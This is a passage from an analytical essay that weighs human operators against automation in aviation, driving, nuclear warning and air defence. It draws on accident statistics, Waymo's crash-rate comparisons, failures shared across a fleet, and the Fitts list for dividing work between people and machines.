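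The two rates are harder to separate in real accident records, because aircraft, engines and weather forecasts improved over the same decades as autopilots. Comparing old manual flying with modern automated flying would therefore overstate how much automation improved safety. Airlines also have more options than the table shows, since they can use autopilots and still have their pilots fly by hand regularly.

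Bainbridge's argument also does not account for every operator failure. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps were working properly until the operators cut them back, so the crew was not taking over from automation that had reached its limits. At Chernobyl, operators had spent hours adjusting the reactor themselves before the test. Poor training and missing information contributed to both accidents, but a sudden takeover after long monitoring does not explain either one.

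## Is the accident record fair to operators?

Much of the case against operators rests on accident statistics. Investigators have implicated human error in 70–80% of civil and military aviation accidents, according to *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019). The usual figure for crashes on American roads is 94%. In 2016 Uber, which was planning a service of small urban aircraft, named pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that moving to full autonomy as quickly as possible was the safest course. Whether the statistics support that conclusion depends on how investigators decide what counts as human error, and on how often people prevent accidents, since accident records omit those cases.

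### Where the 94% figure comes from

From 2005 to 2007, researchers from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated 5,470 crashes at the scene. The crashes involved cars and other light vehicles, and were weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationwide. NHTSA's two-page summary of the results, *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), says the researchers normally gave each crash one "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. This was often the last failure in a longer chain.

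The researchers assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the environment, such as a slick road, in another 2%. In the rest they could not tell. The drivers' reasons were of several kinds:

| Type of driver error | Share of drivers' critical reasons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 41% | Inattention, distraction, not looking properly |
| Decision | 33% | Driving too fast for conditions, misjudging a gap |
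| Performance | 11% | Overcorrecting, poor steering |
| Non-performance | 7% | Mostly falling asleep |
| Other | 8% | |

The same note warns readers not to treat a critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault, but many people have done so. The headline of the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Survey* (2019) put drivers "at fault in 94% of crashes", although the article below it gave NHTSA's definition. A Maine resident who sent NHTSA's note to the state legislature wrote, in an argument about vehicle safety inspections, that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%. But the researchers had mostly just looked at the vehicles from the outside, so they could easily have missed internal faults. Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) objects to this use of the number. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, traces an older version of the claim to a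 1979 study that found driver error contributed to 92.6% of accidents.

Giving each crash a single reason hides how causes combine. Suppose a driver takes a bend a little too fast on worn tyres and skids on ice. A slower approach, better tyres or a gritted road might each have prevented the crash, but only one of the speed, the tyres and the ice can be its critical reason. The last failure will usually be the driver's, because drivers keep steering and braking until impact.

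The percentage also depends on who does the driving. People drove nearly every vehicle in the survey, so people made almost all the driving mistakes. If software drove every car, a similar survey would assign most critical reasons to software, even if it crashed a tenth as often as people do.

The 94% figure is even weaker evidence about unanticipated conditions. Recognition errors and falling asleep make up nearly half of the critical reasons assigned to drivers. These are mostly failures at a familiar task, so they are evidence about *a* rather than *b* in the earlier notation.

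### Why investigations stop at the operator

Investigators officially attribute 60–80% of accidents to operators, but Perrow, cited by Meshkati, guessed that the true figure might be 30–40%. He also suggested a motive for blaming operators. If the design is at fault, the owner faces expensive shutdowns and alterations, and if the management is at fault, the people in charge are under threat. Blaming the operator "preserves the system", and the company need only promise better training.

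One less cynical explanation is that investigators may trace causes back only until they run out of resources, as Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues point out in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a 2019 NASA report. An operator's last action is usually the easiest cause to find, whereas a design decision may be decades old and buried in another company's records.

Investigators can also nearly always find a broken rule. Holbrook and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, which compared each aircraft's track with the published arrival route. Only 12.4% stayed within 300 feet of the required heights and a mile of the required path throughout. The analysis could not establish why the others deviated, and some were probably avoiding bad weather. But if a random flight from this set had crashed, an investigator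 would have had about a seven in eight chance of finding a departure from procedure, even if the departure had nothing to do with the crash.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, distinguish work as imagined from work as done. They argue that no procedure fits every situation, and cite studies in which breaking the rules was safer than following them. An investigator who assumes people normally follow the written procedure will therefore mistake an ordinary departure from it for the cause of an accident.

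### Judging an action when the outcome is known

Hindsight bias makes this problem worse. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, along with four possible outcomes. One group did not learn the outcome, and each of the others read that a different one of the four had happened. Fischhoff then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

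In Fischhoff's experiments, people gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened. At least three of the four groups had read a false outcome, so better knowledge of history does not explain the effect. Fischhoff also asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still overestimated how much they would have foreseen. His participants were not accident investigators, but the result suggests that even a conscientious investigator cannot remove the bias just by trying to ignore the outcome.

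Holbrook and colleagues found a similar weakness in aviation safety databases, which tend to class an action as good or bad by how the flight ended. Rejecting a take-off counts as a positive action, for example, but whether it is safer than continuing depends on the circumstances. This method misses recklessness that doesn't end in an accident, and it can class a sound decision as bad because the plane crashed.

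The safety researcher Sidney Dekker and others therefore advise investigators to ask why an action made sense to the person at the time, given what that person could see, knew and was trying to do. The answer can change the remedy. In December 1984, a toxic gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed about 3,800 people. Meshkati reports that about two hours before the leak, a gauge showed the pressure in the storage tank rising from 3 to 10 pounds per square inch. The operators assumed the gauge was broken.

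The operators had reason to doubt the warning they seem to have ignored. The tank's pressure, temperature and level instruments had been malfunctioning for more than a year, and a pressure of 20 could show as 2. The operators discovered the leak when their eyes began to water. Anyone who worked there would have learned to distrust an odd reading. The company needed to repair its gauges, because telling operators to take them seriously would have achieved little.

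### Does this leave anybody responsible?

Dekker's question can seem to excuse everyone. Almost every action makes sense to the person who takes it. A surgeon might drink before operating, for example, to steady the hands. The same reasoning would excuse the managers at Bhopal, who presumably had budgets to meet, and the engineers behind any faulty machine. Investigators who blame managers instead of operators may only have stopped looking for causes at a different point.

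Explaining an operator's action is different from excusing it, though it is reasonable to worry that the two will be confused. A fairer test of responsibility is whether other people with the same training and information would have done the same. A surgeon who drinks before an operation fails that test, because most surgeons would not. The crew at Three Mile Island has a stronger defence, because it cut back the emergency water much as another crew had done at Davis-Besse. Rejecting one false charge against operators also does not clear them of the rest. The international panel that changed its verdict on Chernobyl still criticised the operators.

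Blame matters much less when comparing operators with automation than it does in court, because operators can fail without being at fault. The President's Commission traced the operators' errors at Three Mile Island to their training, procedures and control room, among other things, but the core was still destroyed. Those errors belong in any estimate of how often people fail in unanticipated conditions, provided the estimate is for operators with that training and that control room. Clearing operators of blame is therefore not enough to refute the argument that they fail as badly as automation does.

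### Designers make human errors too

Bainbridge pointed out that designers are people, and that their errors stay in the automation after the operator is removed. Engineers decided not to protect the number conversion that led to the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket. That loss can count as a failure of automation, because no operator was involved, or as human error, because people wrote and approved the software.

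The choice can change the statistics greatly. Suppose investigators attribute 50 of 100 accidents to operator error, 30 to mistakes in the automation's design, and 20 to worn-out hardware.

| What counts as human error | Human error | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' errors only | 50% | 50% |
| Operators' and designers' errors | 80% | 20% |

Both rows are defensible, but the 80% in the second row does not justify replacing operators with software. Thirty of those 80 accidents came from the design of the automation, so they are a reason to be careful with software.

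When a company is deciding whether to automate, it is better to ask which accidents removing the operator would prevent. The 30 design errors would remain, and designers would have new opportunities to make more. The 50 operator errors would disappear whatever their cause, including what Meshkati calls design-induced errors, which a confusing control panel or a false gauge forces on the operator. But a better panel might also prevent many of these design-induced errors, perhaps at a lower cost, so the 50 overstate what the company would gain specifically by automating.

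In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a sensor gave false readings, the software acted on them, and the pilots failed to recover. Hollnagel and Dekker emphasise Boeing's insistence that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training, and conclude that the crews "didn't stand much of a chance". Someone who had to choose a single critical reason could pick the sensor, the programmers, the managers or the pilots, and the choice would determine which category the crashes were counted under.

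### The recoveries nobody counts

Accident files also leave out the occasions when people prevented an accident. Holbrook and colleagues compare this with a problem from the Second World War, when Allied planners wanted to armour their aircraft where returning planes had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the parts with no holes, because planes hit there had not come back. Aviation has the opposite gap, since investigators study the few flights that fail and know much less about why the others succeed.

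Holbrook tried to compare how often pilots successfully manage malfunctions with how often human error contributes to accidents. From 2007 to 2016, airlines made about 244 million jet departures, of which 388 ended in accidents. If human error contributed to 80% of those accidents, it contributed to about 310. If pilots had to manage a malfunction on 20% of ordinary flights, they did so successfully about 48.8 million times. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article from the American pilots' union, expresses this as a slogan-like ratio of more than 157,000 interventions for every accident to which human error contributed.

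The 20% figure comes from PARC/CAST (2013), a report by a government and industry working group on cockpit automation, not from NASA's own measurements. Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023) explain in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning as Expected* that trained observers collected the data by watching crews on ordinary flights. They also word the finding more cautiously than Holbrook and colleagues, who write that 20% of flights have malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention". Chandra and colleagues say only that malfunctions were a threat to managing the flight path on 20% of flights. An observer could record a threat that the crew had to do little more than monitor.

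The ratio depends even more on how many of those malfunctions would have caused an accident if the crew had done nothing. Nobody knows, so this table tries several possibilities:

| Share of malfunctions that would have become accidents | Accidents prevented | Prevented for each one attributed to human error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 157 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 16 |
| 1 in 157,000 | 310 | 1 |
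| 1 in 1 million | 49 | 0.16 |

The record reflects well on pilots unless almost all the malfunctions were harmless. That seems plausible for failures like a broken display with a working spare, but much less so for an engine failure. The PARC/CAST group also found that malfunctions were a factor in 15% of the 26 accidents it studied, or about four, compared with the 20% of normal flights on which they posed a threat. The two measures differ and the number of accidents is small, but the comparison fits the idea that most malfunctions are either minor or well within a crew's ability.

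Most of these recoveries were also probably within the crew's competence envelope. Manufacturers foresee many malfunctions and write a checklist for each, and Chandra and colleagues found several cases in which pilots followed one and it worked. Following a good checklist is valuable, but a program might be able to do it too. Recoveries from faults that no checklist covers are more relevant here, and the 20% figure does not separate them from the rest.

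Accident records also leave out automation's successes. When an autopilot corrects for a gust, or an emergency pump starts on time and keeps running, no one files an incident report. Any comparison that includes pilots' successes should include these too.

Still, accident files give a worse picture of operators than a complete record would. Holbrook and Null (2023) warn in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* that designers who see only people's failures may build systems that prevent people from stepping in and that lack the abilities operators were quietly supplying. In a study that Hollnagel and Dekker describe, operating-room staff went through a long set-up before every heart operation because their new monitoring equipment would not otherwise show rapid changes in blood pressure properly. They did this so routinely that they called the result the "normal" screen,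 but without their work the equipment's record would have been much worse.

### Petrov and the false missile warning

Some recoveries are dramatic enough to be recorded. The most famous is Stanislav Petrov's decision on 26 September 1983 to treat a Soviet system's warning of five American missiles as a malfunction and report it as one. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reports that a program that should have filtered out sunlight reflected from clouds failed. An attack was easier to believe at the time because the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, as the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes.

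Petrov cited the small number of missiles, but he also spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut" and put the odds of a real attack at about even. An officer that unsure could easily have made the opposite decision. Even if officers in his position judged correctly only half the time, the one on duty would have had a 50% chance of being right, so this single success shows very little about how reliable they were.

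It is also uncertain how much depended on Petrov. According to Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), a blog post that quotes him, an automatic alert had already gone to the general staff because there appeared to be several missiles. An encyclopedia entry reproduced on RallyPoint, a website for military personnel, quotes a 2006 statement by Russia's mission to the United Nations that nuclear retaliation required several sources to confirm an attack. Neither website is a strong source, and the Russian government had an interest in making its system sound safe. But both accounts suggest that other people or sensors might have caught the error, though they might also have added to the pressure to retaliate.

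The reaction of Petrov's superiors illustrates why such recoveries can go unreported. RFE/RL says they first praised him and later reprimanded him over his paperwork. He said the false alarm had embarrassed senior officers and scientists.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth. Three units supplied its computers with data such as speed and angle of attack, so a fault in one should not have mattered. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, describes how one unit began sending brief false values while the aircraft was at 37,000 feet. Two minutes later the flight control computers reacted to false angle-of-attack readings by pitching the nose down. The movement threw people around the cabin and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers.

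The designers had included checks against bad data, but repeated false readings from a single unit could get past them in one specific situation. A second, less severe pitch-down followed. The pilots regained control both times but could not rule out another pitch-down. They declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, about 47 minutes after the second one. The investigators judged their response timely and appropriate.

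The 737 MAX crashes began with a similar fault. But the Qantas pilots were seven miles up, while the MAX crews had only recently taken off and their software kept pushing the nose down, so the different outcomes don't show that the Qantas pilots were simply better. Chandra and colleagues reviewed all three accidents, along with two others that American aviation officials had picked as relevant. They concluded that experience helps crews and time pressure can hurt them, though they call their observations somewhat speculative.

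### What a rescue can prove

Petrov and the Qantas pilots show that people can sometimes cope when automation fails in a way its designers did not expect. We can't tell from these cases how often people succeed, because rescues are retold selectively, just as disasters are. General George Butler, a former head of the US Strategic Air Command, thought the world had escaped nuclear war through "some combination of skill, luck and divine intervention", according to Russia Matters, and he suspected that skill was not the main part.

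Rescues are also misleading for a less obvious reason. Rejecting what a machine is doing is right only when the machine is wrong:

| | Automation was right | Automation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepted it | Routine operation, rarely reported | Patriot shootdowns, 2003 |
| Operator overrode it | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Petrov, 1983; Qantas flight 72, 2008 |

An officer who dismissed every missile warning would have matched Petrov's success in 1983, but would also have ignored a real attack. One who believected every warning would have recognized a real attack but been fooled by the false alarm Petrov dismissed. An operator improves on the machine only by telling false warnings from real ones. To measure that ability, researchers would need to know how often operators accepted and overrode the machine, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The famous stories come from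 three of these four combinations. Most cases fall in the fourth, routine operation, in which the machine is right and the operator accepts its output.

Recorded flight data could fill in some of the missing numbers. Holbrook describes a trial with 1,000 flights, half of which were going too fast as they descended through 1,000 feet. An algorithm learned which conditions tended to precede this, and the researchers then looked for the same conditions on flights that had ended normally. On some of those flights, the pilot had noticed the problem early and slowed the aircraft or its descent. An airline could use this method to count recoveries and failures in the same set of flights, but only for a danger that someone has already defined.

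## Which fails less on the same task, and is an equal failure rate equally dangerous?

Pilots and autopilots share most flights, so it's hard to say which fails less. Driving is easier to study because people drive the same streets as driverless taxis, crashes are common enough to count, and Waymo publishes how far its taxis travel. Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. But a lower average crash rate doesn't show that they are less dangerous, because a fault in their shared software can affect every car at once.

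### What a fair comparison needs

Failure rates can be compared fairly only if the person and the machine do the same task. An autopilot that flies in calm air and hands over to the pilot in storms could have a better record than the pilot, even if the pilot is better in both conditions.

Human and automated drivers also have to be compared in the same conditions. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A driverless fleet that worked only in Phoenix, and was as safe as the human drivers there, would have 71% fewer injury crashes per mile than San Francisco's drivers. Waymo tries to avoid this problem by using local crash records and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the figures on how far people drive are annual averages. Crash rates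 are higher late at night, so this could bias the result if taxis and private cars are driven at different times.

Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers are comparable only if they count the same events. Companies that run driverless cars have to report even very minor crashes, but NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. Waymo adjusts for this by dividing the injury-crash rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.

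A less obvious error is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A small fleet's cars rarely hit each other, so each of its crashes usually adds one crashed vehicle to its total. Comparing the fleet's rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make the fleet look nearly 1.8 times as bad as it was.

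Finally, both the automated system and the human operators need enough exposure for rare events to show up. Researchers can show that an automated fleet has fewer minor collisions long before they can show that it kills fewer people.

### How often do driverless taxis crash?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. This table compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance:

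| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The ranges include chance variation in Waymo's crashes but are calculated as if the human rates were exact. Chance has little effect on the human rates because people drive billions of miles in these cities, but a mistake in one of the adjustments could shift a whole row.

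The reduction in injuries would still be about 74% without any allowance for unreported human crashes. The figure for serious injuries is more fragile because it is based on three crashes. Waymo leaves a case out of this category if it doesn't have the police report by the time it publishes, and one more crash would lower the reduction from 95% to 93%.

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 Waymo would expect from human drivers, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes instead of an expected 72. The improvement was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 instead of an expected 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

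Waymo did this analysis itself, but used peer-reviewed methods. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied them to the first 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction at junctions. An earlier company paper, covering 7.1 million miles, put the reduction in injury crashes at 80%. The estimate has hardly changed while the mileage has grown 38-fold, so the early result was probably not luck.

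CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan, a transport researcher at the University of Michigan, who thinks Waymo now drives enough miles for direct comparisons with people. She adds that the consistent results across cities support the conclusion.

### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read crash reports from Waymo and other companies and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of 736 crashes on public roads. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Allowing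 for chance alone, the reduction ranges from about 59% to 75%, and the researchers' judgement about which crashes to keep adds some uncertainty.

IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, very close to Waymo's figure. The overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in injury crashes. Both San Francisco figures could be right, because the two studies count different crashes over different years, and the result depends heavily on which crashes a study counts.

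IIHS had to get the mileage from Waymo, and no other driverless car company publishes its mileage figures, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for the other fleets. A company with a poor record also has less reason to publish them, so Waymo's results are weak evidence about driverless cars in general.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares types of crash, which avoids the need for the missing mileage data. It covers every company that reports driverless crashes to the US government. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times one ran into them (95% interval 5 to 23). For human drivers, the two numbers were equal. This suggests that many of Waymo's remaining rear-end crashes began with someone else's mistake. A car that brakes abruptly could also provoke such crashes, but Jang found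 no sign of this in the data.

The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and reached a similar view of who was responsible. The crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off, which was a mechanical failure, not a software error.

Another possible bias is that driverless taxis often travel empty, with no passengers to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars had no passenger when they crashed. Someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars may therefore exaggerate the reduction in injuries, but they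 can't explain the reduction in crashes severe enough to set off airbags.

### Do lower crash rates mean the cars handle surprises better?

Waymo's human benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. That is the right benchmark for measuring how driverless taxis affect a city's current crash rate. Sober, attentive drivers would be harder to outperform, but nobody records how many miles they drive. There are no suitable public figures for professional taxi drivers either.

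The age of the cars makes less difference. CleanTechnica calls for a comparison with human-driven cars as new as Waymo's, because newer cars have better safety equipment. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, made such a comparison using insurance claims over 25 million miles. According to Waymo, its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than the human-driven fleet as a whole.

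The bigger problem for the parity argument is that a crash rate mixes ordinary driving with unanticipated conditions. Software doesn't fall asleep, so much of its advantage probably comes from a lower *a*, the chance of failure inside the competence envelope. The data are compatible with almost any value of *b*, the chance of failure outside it. Suppose that once every 10 million miles a car meets a situation its designers didn't foresee, and that it always has an injury crash when it does. This would add only 0.1 crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's actual rate of 0.67 and the human benchmark of 3.77. A car could therefore fail in every unanticipated condition and still have a low overall crash rate.

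Waymo argues, fairly, that its cars must handle difficult situations, because at its scale a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car is a regular event. But engineers can prepare for anything that happens regularly, so the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco was a better test of surprise. Most of what went wrong there would not appear in these figures, because a stationary taxi counts only if something hits it. The figures also reflect the help of remote staff who answer the cars' requests, so they don't show how the software would perform alone.

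Averages can also hide conditions in which a machine does worse than people. Jang cites a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that matched 2,100 accidents involving automated vehicles with 35,113 involving human drivers. Automated vehicles were less likely to have an accident in most of the matched scenarios, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and about twice as likely while turning. The study included cars that only assist a human driver, so its results may not apply to Waymo.

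Automation can also cover a known human weakness without taking over the whole task. Automatic emergency braking stops a car when the driver fails to react to something ahead. According to figures Waymo cites, it roughly halves the crashes in which the equipped car hits the one in front. These make up about a quarter of all crashes, so the system could prevent perhaps one crash in eight. It needs to recognise only one kind of danger, and the driver remains responsible for everything else.

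### How many miles does a claim about deaths need?

Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths, but a rough calculation gives the scale. Scharre cites more than 30,000 road deaths a year in the United States. Over 3.2 trillion miles, that is about one per 100 million miles. (The two numbers come from different years and include motorways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.)

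If a fleet had the human death rate, the chance that it would drive *m* hundred million miles without a death would be:

*e*^(−*m*)

This falls to 5% when *m* is 3. A fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than human drivers. Waymo's 271 million miles would fall slightly short even if none of its crashes had been fatal.

A fleet that has deaths must drive much farther. Suppose its true death rate is half the human one. Over 1.2 billion miles, human drivers would have caused about 12 deaths and the fleet about 6. A fleet no better than human drivers would have a 4.6% chance of 6 or fewer deaths, so 6 would be just few enough to support the claim that the fleet is safer. If it had 7 or 8 through bad luck, it would have to keep driving.

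By then Waymo's software would have changed many times. The company combines the miles from all versions because dividing them would leave too few for each. This is a reasonable way to measure what the service has done so far, but a good record from older versions can't rule out a new fault in the latest one.

Simulation can give an earlier indication. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because people had caused all of these crashes, the method could not reveal a kind of crash that only software would have.

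### A thousand machines with the same average

Even a perfectly measured failure rate leaves out whether failures come one at a time or all together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 identical machines, and each has a 0.001 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly *k* machines fail on the same day is:

C(1000, *k*) × 0.001^*k* × 0.999^(1000 − *k*)

Here C(1000, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* machines out of 1,000. On average, one machine fails each day, and ten or more would fail on the same day about once every 25,500 years.

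Now suppose that the machines never fail separately, but that a shared fault stops all of them on one day in a thousand. Each machine still has a 0.001 chance of failing on any day, so its failure rate is unchanged:

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Days with ten or more failures | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
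| Days when everything fails | Practically none | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of a whole year without a failure | Practically none | 69% |

The last row shows why a short trial can mislead. After a year, the machines with independent failures would have broken down about 365 times. Those with the shared fault would more likely than not have had no breakdowns, and a manager who looked only at that year's record would choose them.

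Even if only 1% of each machine's chance of failure comes from the shared fault and the other 99% is independent, all 1,000 machines will stop together about once in 274 years. That is about 93 times as often as ten or more would stop together if their failures were fully independent.

Whether this matters depends on whether many failures at once do more harm than the same number spread out. If the machines sell drinks, 1,000 failures on one day probably do about as much harm as one failure a day for 1,000 days. But suppose they are ambulances, and the city can manage with up to 50 out of service. With independent failures, it would practically never run short. With the shared fault, the failure rate would be the same, but on one day in a thousand the city would be 950 ambulances short and some patients couldn't get help. That is an average shortage of 0.95 ambulances a day.

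Machines that share a flaw fail together only if they also share a trigger, as NATS's main program and its backup did when they received the same flight plan. A hidden fault that is triggered on a different day in each machine does less damage, because people can learn about it from the first failure.

### People also fail alike, and software is easier to correct

Defenders of automation can object that human failures are not independent either. The crews at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island made the same error because the industry had taught them the same thing. If 1,000 operators learn the same wrong rule, they can share a flaw just as 1,000 machines can.

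This weakens the case for people, but the two crews faced stuck valves 18 months apart, so the industry had time to warn the second crew, although it failed to do so. Separate plants rarely have the same emergency at the same time, whereas machines on one network can all receive a bad instruction within seconds. People lose much of this protection when an event reaches all of them at once, as a national false alarm would, though even then they may not all respond in the same way.

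Defenders also reply that a company can correct a whole fleet with one update. In the example above, suppose engineers find the shared fault after its first appearance and remove it for good. The company would have 1,000 failures on one day and none afterwards. Machines that fail independently would reach the same total after about 1,000 days and continue to fail. Retraining 1,000 people takes much longer than updating a fleet, and some will forget the training.

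A large fleet can also quickly reveal a fault shared by all its cars. Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week. At 4 million miles, they should have fewer than 3 injury crashes in a typical week. If a bad update made them only as safe as the average human driver, they would have about 15, and the company would probably notice within days.

This reply is persuasive for faults that are frequent or survivable, but much weaker where the first failure is a disaster. The same network that delivers a correction can also deliver a new fault to every machine. A company can reduce that danger by updating 10 machines before the other 990, so that a fault that appears at once stops only those 10. But if the fault is triggered only by a condition that occurs on one day in a thousand, a week's trial will miss it more than 99% of the time.

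### Damage potential

The harm a failure causes also depends on the system's damage potential, which combines the inherent hazard of the task with the time before someone corrects the failure. Scharre notes that hazard depends on the surroundings as well as the machine, so a driverless car is much less hazardous on a closed track than on a crowded street.

For weapons, Scharre adds the speed of firing, the amount of ammunition and the distance the weapon can travel. He also asks commanders to consider the combined damage potential of all identical weapons in use. A simple formula for the number of wrong shots is:

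number of units × shots per minute × minutes until someone stops them

In an invented example, one air-defence crew mistakes friendly aircraft for enemies and fires two wrong shots, five minutes apart, before headquarters intervenes after ten minutes. Twenty automatic batteries with the same flaw each fire once a minute for the same ten minutes, making 200 wrong shots, or 80 if each battery carries only four missiles. Even if such episodes are equally common under human and automatic control, the automatic batteries do 40 to 100 times as much damage. They would have to go wrong 40 to 100 times less often to do the same harm in the long run.

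The result depends on all 20 batteries meeting the same trigger and on nobody stopping them sooner. An attentive supervisor who stopped them after one minute would reduce the 200 shots to 20. The weapon's design also matters. Scharre compares single-use missiles with drones that return to base, assuming both have the same sensors and targeting software. A missile can hit only one wrong target, but a drone carrying several weapons could keep attacking.

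A human operator whose single action can destroy a plant may do as much harm as a machine in the same position. But one person usually controls one plant at a time, and colleagues may notice a mistake they have seen before. Some machine errors are harder to anticipate. Scharre describes image classifiers that labeled wavy lines or static-like patterns as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. People would not make that mistake, so a supervisor might not think to watch for it.

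These considerations matter less for taxis than for weapons. A crash usually harms a few people and stops the car, so Waymo's large reduction in crashes is probably worth a moderate risk of fleet-wide failures. That could change if a city depended on one company's software for most of its transport, including emergency vehicles.

### Where nobody can measure the difference

Good comparisons between human operators and automated systems are hard to find in air defence. When a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, Brookings reports, and the system for identifying friendly aircraft also failed. The crew therefore had less information than a fair test of human judgement requires.

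The US Army later required crews to use manual mode against aircraft and cruise missiles. Crews still usually use automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to deliberate much. Shootdowns before and after this change are hard to compare because each war has a different mix of missiles and friendly aircraft. Crews also use the two modes against different targets, so a lower error rate in one mode could simply mean that its targets were easier to identify.

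The comparison is even harder for nuclear warning, because a fair one would require real attacks as well as false alarms. No nuclear-armed country has had to detect a real nuclear missile attack, so nobody knows how often people or machines would miss one. Officers such as Petrov have also worked with automatic sensors, so the absence of a mistaken launch is a record of people and machines working together.

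That absence is also weak evidence of a low risk. If the yearly chance of a mistaken launch stayed constant, sixty years without one would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance was below about 5%. At 5% a year, a mistaken launch would be more likely than not within 14 years. Exercises can provide more cases, but officers may judge a warning differently if they suspect it is a drill. Any claim that people or machines would fail less often at this task relies on an analogy with other work. Driving is a poor analogy because engineers have had millions of crashes to learn from.

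## How should work be divided when both people and automation can fail?

For many dangerous tasks, nobody knows whether people or automation would fail less often. Someone still has to divide the work between them and decide which can override the other when they conflict.

### Giving each task to whoever does it better

An obvious method is to compare abilities. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of American air traffic control. It included 11 statements, now known as the Fitts list, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce. In shortened form, they are:

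| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly and applying great force precisely |
| Perceiving patterns | Routine, repetitive tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning and computation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
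| Judgement | |

Parts of the list are out of date because machines now learn patterns from examples. Its compilers had warned that they could not foresee what later machines would do, and in 1962 Fitts himself called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a good approximation because engineers tend to automate routine work and leave diagnosis and planning to operators. That shows how engineers divide the work, but not whether the division is safe.

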